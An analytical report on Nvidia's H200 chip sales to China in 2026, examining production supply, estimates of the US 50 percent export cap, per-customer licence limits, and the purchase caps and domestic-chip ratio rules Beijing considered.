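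Nvidia's statement could still be literally true, because it covers only Nvidia's own ability to supply US customers. IFP considered a case in which Nvidia bought more capacity for the H200 instead of using what it had already reserved. Nvidia's US customers would then receive their Blackwells on time, but other chip designers would get less capacity. Google's TPU v7 would be especially affected, since it uses the same memory stacks and type of packaging as the H200. The export rule would still count this as a diversion, because it protects factory capacity for all US users, not just Nvidia's customers.

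Nvidia's later statements cast doubt on whether it had spare capacity. In August the company told investors that its customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in the following financial year. It expected growth of only about 70 percent because it could not get enough supply, and it did not expect the bottleneck to end before early 2028.

### Why Nvidia might have preferred to make Blackwells

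Nvidia also had a financial reason to limit H200 production. It would have kept $20,250 from each $27,000 H200 after a $6,750 tariff. An H200 uses three-quarters as many memory stacks as a B200, so a B200 needed to sell for only $27,000 to bring in as much per stack. The B200 is more than twice as fast and almost certainly sold for more than that. It also costs more to make, so this comparison does not give the difference in profit.

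Before the Reuters story appeared, *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), by the analysis firm TechInsights, argued that Chinese buyers would compete directly with Nvidia's existing customers for scarce chips, which could let Nvidia raise prices enough to cover the 25 percent charge or more. On the August call, Nvidia said that its Hopper shipments were earning a lower gross margin than the company's average of about 75 percent.

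Nvidia had already paid to make the 700,000 chips in stock and had few other buyers for them, so it could make money by selling them to China even at a price too low to justify building more. This may be why its December plan was to ship from stock first and to open orders for new production only in the second quarter.

### Production starts, stops and restarts

In December, Nvidia asked TSMC for H200 production that would probably start in the second quarter of 2026. Some H200s were already in production by January, when, according to IFP, Huang said that Nvidia had "fired up our supply chain" and that H200s were "flowing through the line". Both accounts can be true if the January chips came from capacity that Nvidia already had and the December request was for more. IFP thought Nvidia had probably begun raising production in December.

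The first interruption came within weeks, when some suppliers of H200 parts paused production after Chinese customs stopped clearing the chips in mid-January. Suppliers had been working around the clock to be ready for shipments as early as March, according to a Financial Times story relayed in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments* (2026). Those that paused reportedly included makers of the printed circuit board. The pause did not necessarily affect TSMC, whose processors go through several more steps before they reach a board.

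On 5 March, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and had moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin. The newspaper cited two people with knowledge of the matter, and neither Nvidia nor TSMC immediately commented to Reuters, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*. By then Nvidia had a US licence for only small amounts, which its existing stock could more than cover.

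IFP treated the move to Vera Rubin as direct evidence that H200s took capacity from chips for US customers. The move does show that Nvidia saw a choice between the two. But TSMC makes Rubin on a 3-nanometre process, so it could not immediately run Rubin wafers on the H200's line. Nvidia may have swapped reserved H200 capacity for Rubin capacity, or TSMC may have converted some equipment earlier than planned. It is unclear from the published accounts which happened, and therefore how many Rubins Nvidia gained by making fewer H200s.

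Twelve days later, at Nvidia's annual conference in San Jose, Huang said the company had purchase orders from Chinese customers and was restarting production. He acknowledged that the outlook had changed in the previous couple of weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026).

Huang said Nvidia was "in the process of restarting" production, so TSMC may not yet have been making H200s again. If the restart took the three months that Wallstreetcn had reported, production would have returned to its earlier level around the middle of June.

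### How many H200s did Nvidia make?

The only published figure for new production is about 250,000, from the Financial Times report in early March. IFP added these chips to the 700,000 in stock for a total of 950,000, assuming Nvidia had sold none in the meantime. That would have covered just under half the orders.

Even this total is uncertain. TrendForce relayed the figure as the number of H200s Nvidia had produced "so far", without giving a starting date. The figure is too low to include every H200 ever made, because Nvidia had sold far more by the end of 2025, so it probably covers only chips made for China. Some of those could already have been part of the 700,000, in which case IFP counted them twice.

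Nvidia had little obvious reason to restart H200 production in March if it already had 950,000 in stock and its licences covered only a fraction of them. IFP suggested that the company had sold some of the stock outside China or meant to keep part of it in the United States. Sales outside China can explain only a small part of the gap unless they recovered sharply from 23,000 a quarter. Nvidia may also have been preparing for larger licences and orders later in the year, or the original figure of 700,000 may have been too high.

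No source gives the number of chips made after the March restart. Nvidia reports its revenue from these sales but not how many chips it has made. The roughly 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong in November do not show whether Nvidia made any after the restart, because it could have supplied them all from the 950,000. By November it had little reason to keep making them. Colette Kress told analysts that month that Nvidia had no current plans for further shipments, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

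The March figure gives a rough estimate of when Nvidia could have reached two million chips if both governments had allowed the sales. If it made 250,000 chips between early January and early March, it was producing about 125,000 a month. Starting from 950,000, it would have reached two million around mid-November 2026. If production instead began in early December, the rate was about 83,000 a month and Nvidia would have reached two million in March 2027. Both dates assume that production never stopped and leave out the time needed for testing in the United States and delivery to China.

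Nvidia's suppliers had worked faster in 2024. Nvidia sold 791,000 Hopper chips in its best quarter that year, or about 264,000 a month, and at that pace the missing 1.05 million would have taken four months. But Blackwell was then only beginning to compete for the same factories and memory. To return to that pace in 2026, Nvidia would have had to make its US customers wait longer for better chips, even though it would have had to certify to the US government that it had not delayed their orders.

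## How many chips did the US 50 percent cap allow?

The January export rule capped exports at half of US shipments. Outside estimates put the cap at about 790,000 to one million H200s, so even if Nvidia had made two million for China, it could have shipped at most about half of them. The exact cap is not public because Nvidia does not publish its US sales of the chip.

### What the rule counts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the cap in two ways. In the rule's explanatory preamble, it compared quantities of the product shipped, but in paragraph (dd), which lists what an applicant must certify, it compared total processing performance (TPP). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's guide for exporters, treats both measures as possible.

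Measuring the cap by TPP or by number of chips gives the same limit for the H200, because every H200 has the same TPP. The limits could differ only if Nvidia applied to export several kinds of chip at once and BIS let it add their TPP together. That is unlikely, because Nvidia has to compare its exports with US shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities".

BIS identifies a chip by five specifications: its TPP, its memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, the memory in its package and its power consumption at full speed. Nvidia therefore could not use its large US sales of the H100, which has less memory, to export more H200s. It also could not claim an allowance for a new chip designed for China, because that chip would have no US shipments on which to base the 50 percent cap. The rule also covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published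 it.

The GH200 probably has to be counted separately too, because its Grace processor adds to its power consumption. If so, the roughly 100,000 GH200s in Nvidia's stock would not have counted against the H200's allowance, but Nvidia would have needed 200,000 US shipments of GH200s to export them all.

The count of US shipments runs from the chip's first commercial delivery in the United States to the date of the licence application. The cap is therefore cumulative and does not reset each year. The Chinese orders were for 2026 alone, so every H200 that Nvidia shipped to fill them would have left less room under the cap for 2027.

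Only chips for use in the United States count towards the total. If a US cloud company put its H200s in a Malaysian data centre, the sale would probably not raise the cap, although IFP thought that chips abroad might qualify if they served users in the United States.

### One limit for all licences

The 50 percent cap applies to the "aggregate" exported to China and Macau, so BIS has to add up all exports of the chip, whoever the customers are. Nvidia therefore could not get around the cap by splitting its exports among many licences. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), interprets the cap the same way. It also takes the policy to cover Hong Kong, so an H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse would count as exported even if it never entered the mainland.

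BIS did not specify how to count licensed chips that have not yet left the United States toward the cap. Suppose the cap is 850,000 and Nvidia has shipped nothing but already holds licences for 800,000 chips. If officials counted only past exports, an application for another 200,000 would pass, and Nvidia would then hold licences for one million. BIS can prevent this by also counting the chips it has already licensed, and it has good grounds to do so because Nvidia must show that its exports "will be" within the limit. The question mattered in 2026 because most of the licensed chips were still unshipped months after approval.

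The cap does not legally ban further exports. An application that does not meet the conditions goes back to a presumption of denial, but officials may still approve it. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, therefore called the rule a statement of current policy, since the administration could change it or approve exports above the threshold whenever it chose.

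### The separate condition on US supply

The H200 was within the rule's technical limits, but Nvidia also had to certify that the exports would not delay US orders or take factory capacity from chips for US users. It could therefore fail to qualify even if its exports were well below the 50 percent cap.

The supply condition covers much more than AI chips. According to IFP, the part about orders protects every advanced chip that Nvidia sells, including those for gaming, and the part about factories also protects other companies' smartphone and server processors. If H200 production for China took capacity from a phone chip for US users, Nvidia would in principle breach the condition. BIS softened the part about orders by allowing for "normal lead times", so an ordinary wait for delivery does not count as a delay.

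The part about factories matters only for newly made H200s, not for those in stock. If BIS had enforced that part strictly during the shortages of 2026, BIS might have allowed no newly made H200s, even with room left under the cap.

CNAS thought the condition was impossible to meet credibly while suppliers were sold out, and IAPS doubted that BIS could check whether it was met. A US company whose order was late could complain, but a factory had no reason to tell BIS whose chips it had postponed. The 50 percent cap is much easier to enforce because each applicant has to report the chip's US shipments to BIS, and officials can calculate the percentage themselves.

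### How CNAS reached 850,000

CNAS estimated the cap by multiplying three numbers:

Cap = H200s sold worldwide × US share of those sales × 0.5

Cap = 2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

CNAS based its figure of two million H200s sold on an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s combined by the end of 2025. CNAS attributed a little under half of these to the H200 because it reached customers only in the second quarter of 2024.

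CNAS based the US share on Epoch AI's survey of AI supercomputers. In early 2025 the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, and other countries apart from China had 11.5 percent. CNAS excluded China because Nvidia could not legally sell H200s there, and put the US share of the remaining computing power at about 85 percent. Dividing 74.4 by 85.9 gives nearly 87 percent, which would raise the cap to about 866,000 chips.

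CNAS then added AMD's MI325X, the only other chip that both qualified under the rule and was subject to the 25 percent tariff. CNAS counted chips in H200-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H200. AMD had sold only 97,000 H200-equivalents of the MI325X, so including it raised the total to about 890,000.

CNAS estimated that the total would have been far higher, at 2.3 million H200-equivalents, if the administration had licensed every chip below the technical limits, including the H100. That was more computing power than the Chinese companies had ordered. But the extra would have come from older Nvidia chips and other AMD chips, each with its own cap, so the limit on H200s would not have changed. CNAS expected the administration to approve only chips on which it could collect the tariff.

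### Why other estimates differ

| Estimate | H200s sold worldwide | US share | H200s allowed | Total with the MI325X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2.0 million | 85% | 850,000 | about 890,000 H200-equivalents |
| IAPS | taken from CNAS | taken from CNAS | no separate figure | 900,000 H200-equivalents |
| IFP | about 2.1 million | 75% | 787,500 | 817,000 to one million chips |

The IAPS figure is the CNAS total, rounded up, so it adds no independent support. IAPS also expected the cap to grow by 150,000 chips a quarter at first, then level off as US customers moved to better chips. That growth would have required US customers to buy 300,000 eligible chips every quarter. IAPS based the rate on Nvidia's production in 2024, but by the last quarter of 2025 combined worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen to 23,000. Even if all of those had been H200s sold to US customers, the cap would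 have grown by only 11,500. The sales figures therefore support the forecasts from CNAS and IFP, which both expected the cap to stay nearly flat.

IFP started from the same Epoch AI total and assumed slightly more H200s, but it put the US share at 75 percent, which is close to the US share of the world's AI computing power, including China's. CNAS's 85 percent fits the H200 better, because Nvidia could not sell the chip in China. But neither group had data on where the H200s went, and the chip's buyers may have been spread across countries differently from owners of AI computers in general.

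IFP set the top of its range at one million to allow for the possibility that Epoch AI had missed some sales or that more than 75 percent of the chips were in the United States. It judged that the true limit for both companies' chips was probably no higher than that.

With two million H200s sold, each percentage point of US share changes the cap by 10,000 chips. The split between H100s and H200s, which gets less attention, matters more. If H200s were 40 percent of the 4.3 million, Nvidia had sold about 1.7 million of them, and if they were 60 percent, about 2.6 million. The cap would then be:

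| US share | 1.7 million sold | 2.0 million sold | 2.6 million sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 553,000 | 650,000 | 845,000 |
| 75% | 638,000 | 750,000 | 975,000 |
| 85% | 723,000 | 850,000 | 1,105,000 |
| 95% | 808,000 | 950,000 | 1,235,000 |

The cap could therefore have been one million chips, but if two million H200s were sold, every one of them would have to have gone to a US customer.

Earlier in the regulatory process, Trump's team also used the figure of one million as an upper limit on shipments, according to *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer*, an early March Bloomberg story by Hawkins and King. Many officials wanted a lower number, and Nvidia had originally proposed a much higher one. The story does not connect the figure to the 50 percent formula. Officials may have calculated it from Nvidia's actual sales, which would mean about two million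 H200s shipped in the United States, or they may have agreed on a round number as a compromise.

### The orders against the cap

The CNAS estimate of 850,000 chips would have covered about 43 percent of the two million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. IFP's lower figure would have covered 39 percent, and the officials' figure of one million would have covered half. At the reported price of $27,000 a chip, Nvidia could have sold about $23 billion worth of H200s under the CNAS estimate, compared with $54 billion for the full orders.

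To fill all the orders within the cap, Nvidia would have needed to ship four million H200s in the United States, nearly as many as all the H100s and H200s it had sold worldwide. By the CNAS estimate, it had shipped 1.7 million there, which left it 2.3 million short. US customers had largely stopped buying the chip, and at the worldwide sales rate of late 2025, selling another 2.3 million would have taken 25 years.

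The cap also left Nvidia little reason to make more H200s. It already had about 700,000 in stock, so only about 150,000 new ones would have fitted under a cap of 850,000, or 250,000 if the GH200s were counted separately.

Nvidia had reportedly made 250,000 H200s by early March, about 100,000 more than the CNAS estimate of the cap. Its decision to restart production later that month is hard to reconcile with that estimate. Nvidia may have been working towards the officials' figure of one million, or it may have known that its US sales were higher than outsiders thought.

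The cap might have been less of an obstacle if Chinese companies could have used the chips abroad. Most of the early H200 licence requests were for use outside China, according to people who spoke to Hawkins and King. Alibaba, for example, applied to put the chips in Malaysian data centres. But the administration ruled this out. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, told lawmakers in mid-January that Chinese companies could not use the H200 to build overseas data centres that would compete with American ones. BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad.

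If the two million orders had the same mix as the licence requests, fewer than one million of the chips were meant for China, and a cap of 850,000 would have covered most of them. The new policy would not have allowed licences for the rest, however high the cap. Nobody has published a breakdown of the orders by location, and companies that could not get licences for chips overseas might have asked for more in China. Hawkins and King asked Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance about this, but none of them answered.

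### A limit for each customer

Nvidia's first licence, in February, covered far fewer chips than the cap allowed, and officials were soon discussing a further restriction.

Under the proposal that Hawkins and King described, no Chinese company could buy more than 75,000 H200s, enough to fill a medium-sized data centre drawing about 100 megawatts. AMD's MI325X would count towards the same limit, so a company could not get more chips by buying from both suppliers. Officials were concerned that one million chips in a single cluster would make one of the world's largest supercomputers, which the 50 percent cap did not prevent.

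For the biggest buyers, the per-customer limit was much tighter than the overall cap. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly wanted more than 200,000 H200s each, but could have bought only 75,000 each. ByteDance's preliminary order of 20,000 would have been well within the limit, though.

Nvidia would have needed at least 12 customers buying close to the maximum to use up a cap of 850,000 chips, and 27 to sell two million. But most applications came from a few large technology companies, and Hawkins and King reported that these could together receive hundreds of thousands of chips at most. Unless many smaller companies each bought tens of thousands of chips, the per-customer limit would have stopped Nvidia's sales before the 50 percent cap did.

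### What Washington approved

By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips. They could buy from Nvidia or through an intermediary, according to Engadget, citing Reuters. Lenovo and Foxconn had licences as distributors, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*.

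Ten companies at 75,000 each could buy 750,000 chips, or 38 percent of the reported orders. If Lenovo and Foxconn were two of the ten and only passed chips on to the others, the other eight could buy 600,000 in total. At the allowance of 100,000 each that James gave in August, ten companies could buy one million, matching the officials' figure.

Much better figures appeared on 19 November, when a congressional committee released licensing records for Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips. Companies had asked to export 3.4 million chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS granted the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, including 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according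 to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

Alibaba's approval matches the reported limit of 75,000 chips, but Tencent's 150,000 is twice that. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) describes Tencent's approval as covering the company and its subsidiaries, so BIS may have given two parts of the group 75,000 each. If so, a large company could get around the limit by applying through several subsidiaries. Otherwise, BIS made an exception for Tencent. Either way, neither 75,000 nor 100,000 was a firm limit for a whole corporate group.

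The total of 879,868 is close to the 890,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS had calculated for the two companies' chips in January, although CNAS measured computing power and the committee counted chips. If BIS enforced the cap, exporters must have shipped at least 1.76 million of these chips for use in the United States, close to CNAS's estimate of 1.8 million H200-equivalents. IFP's lower estimate of 817,000 chips would then be too low. The records therefore support the CNAS estimate, provided that BIS enforced the cap and nearly all the approved chips were H200s and MI325Xs.

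The cap may also explain why BIS approved only about a quarter of what companies had requested. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told CNBC that the proportion suggested BIS was not approving everything "willy nilly". But BIS could not have approved many more chips within the 50 percent limit, even if it had not examined any customers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. An Nvidia spokesperson disputed that the process was rushed, telling CNBC that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

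The 3.4 million figure is well above the two million chips in the Reuters story, but it is weak evidence that the orders were real. It includes AMD's chips, and a distributor and its customer could both have applied for the same chips. Some of the applications may also date from before the administration ruled out use abroad. Nvidia's applications listed two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called fake and suspected of being smuggling fronts. Neither company replied to CNBC's requests for comment. An application also does not commit anyone to buy, and as of 11 May the shipments' status in the records was "approved, not shipped".

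BIS appears to have continued licensing new buyers after that. In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that licences were reaching a broader group of companies. Reuters found the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE among the licensed buyers in documents described in The Standard's *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidias H200 chips documents show*. The May total may already have included some of these licences. If BIS approved many more chips beyond the 879,868, either it had evidence that US sales were higher than CNAS had estimated, or it expected some of the earlier licences to go unused.

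## What would a Beijing purchase cap have meant for the orders?

Even with a US licence, a Chinese company could not import the chips if its own government blocked them. Two days after Washington released its export rule, Nikkei Asia reported that Beijing was drafting its own limit on purchases.

### The Nikkei report

On 15 January 2026, Nikkei Asia, a Japanese-owned news magazine, cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that China's central government was drafting rules on purchases of foreign AI chips. The rules would probably regulate the total volume of cutting-edge chips Chinese companies could buy from foreign makers, according to Reuters' summary in Business Recorder, *China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips, Nikkei Asia reports* (2026). Nvidia could then make some sales, which an outright ban would have prevented. The report didn't give a figure for the permitted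 volume. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Nvidia declined to comment.

IBTimes UK's *China Moves to Rein in NVIDIA H200 Chips* reported that Beijing might issue its first approvals by the end of January. Companies would have to justify their purchases, and officials might decide which companies qualified and how many chips each could have. Officials were meeting the large technology groups frequently to find out how they used foreign chips and why Chinese chips could not do the same work. They had also asked about interest in Blackwell chips, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

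Reuters' summary suggests a cap on the national total, while TaiwanPlus' *Beijing Reportedly Drafting Rules for Nvidia H200 Chip Imports* describes something closer to an allowance for each company, since the rules would determine which companies got chips and how many. Officials could combine the two by dividing a national total among companies. They could also approve applications one at a time without setting a total in advance.

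It was also unclear which chips the rules would count and over what period. A cap on all cutting-edge foreign chips would include AMD's, so every MI325X that a Chinese company bought would leave room for one fewer H200. The US cap is cumulative, but Beijing could have set a yearly one. At 400,000 H200s a year, China would have reached a US cap of about 850,000 early in the third year.

A cap on purchases would cover chips that a Chinese company kept in Hong Kong, but a cap on imports to the mainland would not. By August, Chinese regulators were letting companies ship H200s to Hong Kong but admitting only small batches to the mainland, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

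### January's other signals

Other reports that month gave very different impressions of how many chips Beijing would accept.

The first was the request in early January that some companies pause their H200 orders. The Information also expected Beijing to make companies buy Chinese AI chips, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, neither confirmed nor denied this, but said that China based its development "on its own strengths" and was willing to cooperate with all parties.

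A day later, Bloomberg reported that Beijing would let companies buy H200s for commercial use, perhaps within the quarter. Beijing would still bar the armed forces, government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises from buying them on security grounds, according to The Decoder. Under those terms, the private internet companies that had reportedly ordered most of the two million chips could still expect to receive some.

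By 13 January The Information was reporting that officials had told some technology companies of a much stricter rule. They would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research laboratories. Companies were to buy the chips only when "necessary", a word the officials did not define. The Decoder suggested that they had left it vague so that they could relax the rule later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing reportedly limiting H200 purchases to those with special circumstances*, the government would decide which applications qualified.

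Reuters reported on 14 January that customs authorities had told customs agents that week that H200s could not enter China. The government had also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. The Nikkei story appeared the next day.

Some of these reports conflict less than they seem to. The customs instruction concerned chips arriving that week, while Nikkei's sources described rules that did not yet exist. Beijing could block all imports until it finished the rules and then admit a limited number. An instruction to buy only what is necessary is also compatible with almost any total.

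The reports about who could buy are harder to reconcile. Five days after Bloomberg reported that commercial buyers would qualify, The Information gave university laboratories as its example of an acceptable buyer. If officials had applied that standard strictly, nearly all the orders would have failed, because laboratories did not need hundreds of thousands of chips. Officials may have changed their minds within the week, or different officials may have given companies different guidance. Later reports fit Bloomberg's version better, since all the buyers they name are internet or AI companies.

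### The approval of more than 400,000 chips

The first number came on 28 January, when four people told Reuters that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s in total by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and that other companies were waiting for later approvals. Officials were still deciding what conditions to attach, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. A fifth person said that the terms were too restrictive and that customers were not yet turning the approvals into orders.

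Huang dismissed the story the next day. But according to Sophia's *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*, Reuters reported in March that Nvidia had won Beijing's approval, and Huang told CNBC much the same. In May, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that the H200 had not yet produced any revenue in China and that Nvidia was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country", according to The Straits Times. In July, The Information reported that Beijing had not yet given local companies permission to buy the chips.

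Taken literally, these accounts cannot all be true. The most likely explanation is that they use "approval" to mean different things. In January Beijing may have agreed in principle to a quantity for three companies without settling the conditions, which would have left them unable to place sensible orders or get their chips through customs. The fifth source's account, in which the approvals were real but unusable, supports this explanation.

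The January story was better sourced than the two million figure, with four sources rather than two. Some outside analysts also accepted it. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, described the three companies as a first batch, and its analyst Wendy Chang called the approvals "a reality check" for China's chip ambitions. But the approvals don't show that any chips were delivered, and the 400,000 figure is best understood as the amount Beijing was prepared to consider at the end of January.

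### Combining the limits

Every H200 bound for China had to fit within several limits at once, so total deliveries could not exceed the smallest of them:

Deliveries ≤ min(orders, supply, US volume cap, Beijing purchase cap)

With orders of two million, a supply of about 950,000 in early March and CNAS's estimate of 850,000 for the US cap, this becomes:

Deliveries ≤ min(2,000,000; 950,000; 850,000; Beijing purchase cap)

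A Beijing cap above roughly 850,000 would therefore have changed nothing, because the US cap would already have stopped the sales.

| Beijing purchase cap | Most H200s that China could receive | Share of two million orders | Value at $27,000 each | Tightest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850,000 | 43% | $23.0 billion | US volume cap |
| 1,000,000 | 850,000 | 43% | $23.0 billion | US volume cap |
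| 600,000 | 600,000 | 30% | $16.2 billion | Beijing |
| 400,000 | 400,000 | 20% | $10.8 billion | Beijing |
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 10% | $5.4 billion | Beijing |

The threshold could be somewhat higher or lower than 850,000. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy* puts the US cap at about one million H200s. It assumes that Nvidia had sold around two million in the United States, whereas CNAS used two million as the worldwide total. With a US cap of one million, the 950,000 chips in Nvidia's hands would have been the tighter limit until it made more. If Nvidia had made no new chips, deliveries would have stopped at 700,000. Caps of 400,000 or 200,000 are well below all of these figures, so the last two rows of the table do not depend on which estimate is right.

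With a cap of 200,000, it hardly matters whether Chinese companies wanted two million chips or 500,000, because either would have exhausted the cap. But if firm demand was only a little over 400,000, as the July report of companies' requests suggests, a cap of 400,000 would have met nearly all of it, even though that is only a fifth of the reported orders.

A Beijing cap of 200,000 chips would have left 1.8 million of the orders unfilled. The US cap on its own would have blocked 1.15 million of those, so the two caps overlap and the blame for the shortfall cannot be divided between the two governments. Removing only the US cap would not have given China any more chips.

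A Beijing cap of up to about 600,000 chips would also have removed the need for new production, since Nvidia could have supplied that many from stock.

The formula gives an upper limit, and actual sales could be lower because some limits apply to each customer separately. In January, Beijing approved 400,000 chips for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent together, but the United States later set a general limit of 75,000 per customer, or 225,000 for the three. Tencent's US approvals came to 150,000, which would raise the total to 300,000 if Alibaba and ByteDance had 75,000 each. US licences would therefore probably have kept the three companies from buying all 400,000, even if Beijing had honoured its January approvals in full.

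### Tying each H200 to Chinese chips

Beijing also considered limiting H200 purchases by a ratio instead of a fixed number. The Information reported in early January that, under this proposal, H200 buyers would also have to buy a set percentage of Chinese AI chips. Tom's Hardware described the requirement as an equal number of Chinese processors or some other ratio, while IBTimes UK described it as a limit on a company's ratio of imported to domestic chips. At the end of January, Reuters still described it as something the authorities had discussed. None of these accounts gives the ratio.

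A tie-in of this kind limits H200 sales indirectly. If a buyer needs *r* Chinese chips for each H200, and *D* Chinese chips are available, then:

H200s bought ≤ *D* ÷ *r*

If 300,000 Chinese chips are available and the rule requires two for every H200, companies can buy at most 150,000 H200s, however many the United States has licensed. If the rule requires only one Chinese chip for every two H200s, *r* is 0.5 and the limit rises to 600,000.

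The effect of a 30 percent rule depends on what the percentage is measured against. If 30 percent of a company's chip purchases must be Chinese, it must buy 30 Chinese chips for every 70 H200s, so *r* is about 0.43. If it must buy Chinese chips equal to 30 percent of its H200s, *r* is 0.3. With the same supply of Chinese chips, the second rule allows over 40 percent more H200s.

It also matters whether officials count chips or computing power. *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the data-centre services company Introl, puts China's AI chip production capacity for 2026 at half the 900,000 H200-equivalents that US policy might allow, or about 450,000. If an H200 equals two to three of the best Chinese accelerators, as Nori Chiou estimated, the same output would be 900,000 to 1.35 million actual chips, or more if many were weaker models.

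| Chinese chips required per H200 (*r*) | Most H200s if officials count computing power | Most H200s if officials count chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900,000 | 1.8 to 2.7 million |
| 1 | 450,000 | 900,000 to 1.35 million |
| 2 | 225,000 | 450,000 to 675,000 |

The equal-number version that Tom's Hardware mentioned would therefore have had no effect on the national total, because the US cap of 850,000 was already lower. If officials had required equal computing power, they would have cut sales to about 450,000, close to the number they reportedly approved later that month. These figures are generous because they assume every Chinese chip goes to a company that also wants H200s. Companies that wanted only Chinese chips, or that could not have H200s for security reasons, would have taken some of the Chinese supply.

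Unlike a fixed cap, a tie-in guarantees Chinese chipmakers a share of the market. If *r* is 1, Nvidia can supply at most half of what these buyers purchase. But the limit rises and falls with Chinese production. If Chinese factories made a third fewer chips than planned, the number of H200s companies could import would also fall by a third, just when they were most short of computing power. Under a fixed cap, they could still import the same number.

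The cost to each buyer would depend on how many Chinese chips it already planned to buy. A company that had planned to buy 100,000 could count them towards the requirement and pay nothing extra. A company with no use for Chinese chips would in effect pay $27,000 for each H200 plus *r* times the price of a Chinese chip. According to IBTimes UK, industry insiders said many companies already expected to have to support local suppliers alongside any foreign purchases. For those companies, the proposal may have affected how many chips they would buy from each source more than their plan to buy from both.

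### Large and small buyers

Beijing could have admitted the same number of chips in several ways, with very different results for individual companies. Take three companies that have ordered 200,000, 20,000 and 1,000 H200s, as part of total orders of two million. The table shows what each would get under three systems, with limits chosen so that the largest company gets the same number under the first two:

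| System | Ordered 200,000 | Ordered 20,000 | Ordered 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National cap of 200,000, shared in proportion to orders | 20,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Limit of 20,000 for each company | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Case-by-case approval | 0 to 200,000 | 0 to 20,000 | 0 to 1,000 |

Sharing a national cap in proportion to orders would cut every order by the same percentage but hurt the smallest companies most. A company that needed 1,000 chips to train a model may have no use for 100, which would fill only 12 modules with four chips left over. ByteDance could still use 20,000 chips even if it had wanted 200,000. Proportional sharing would also reward companies for inflating their orders. If Beijing allocated chips first come, first served, companies with cash, staff and data centres ready would probably get most of them.

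A per-company limit affects only large buyers. It is a weak way to restrict imports because the total grows with the number of buyers. At 20,000 chips each, 50 companies could buy a million.

Beijing seems to have used case-by-case approval, under which the result depends on what officials value. By August the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, had to approve every H200 purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The system favoured big companies, three of which received the first reported approvals. MERICS observed that smaller companies with less urgent computing needs were being drawn towards Chinese chips.

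The application process probably reinforced this. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), citing The Information, reports that companies had to explain why they needed the Nvidia product rather than a local one. Chinese processors were weakest at training very large models, so companies doing that had a good case, unlike small companies that mainly wanted to run finished models. But in the summer officials also told DeepSeek to expect approval, even though it was a start-up much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance, presumably because of the quality of its models.

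Case-by-case approval suited officials because they could let in more chips when computing power was scarce and fewer when Chinese chipmakers needed orders, without announcing a change of policy. But buyers have to arrange buildings, electricity and networking long before they switch on a large cluster, and a company could not sensibly do that without knowing whether it would receive 5,000 chips or 50,000.

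### The July plan

The closest thing to an actual cap was a plan The Information reported on 8 July 2026, citing two people with direct knowledge. China planned to let some of its biggest AI companies buy a small number of H200s, and officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in the preceding weeks that they might soon receive permission. Beijing was still working out the number, but it could be fewer than 200,000 in total, according to Sophia.

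The South China Morning Post's own source said the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of the chip. This makes the plan's existence fairly solid. But by Feng's account the source gave no quantity, so the figure of 200,000 still depends on The Information's two sources.

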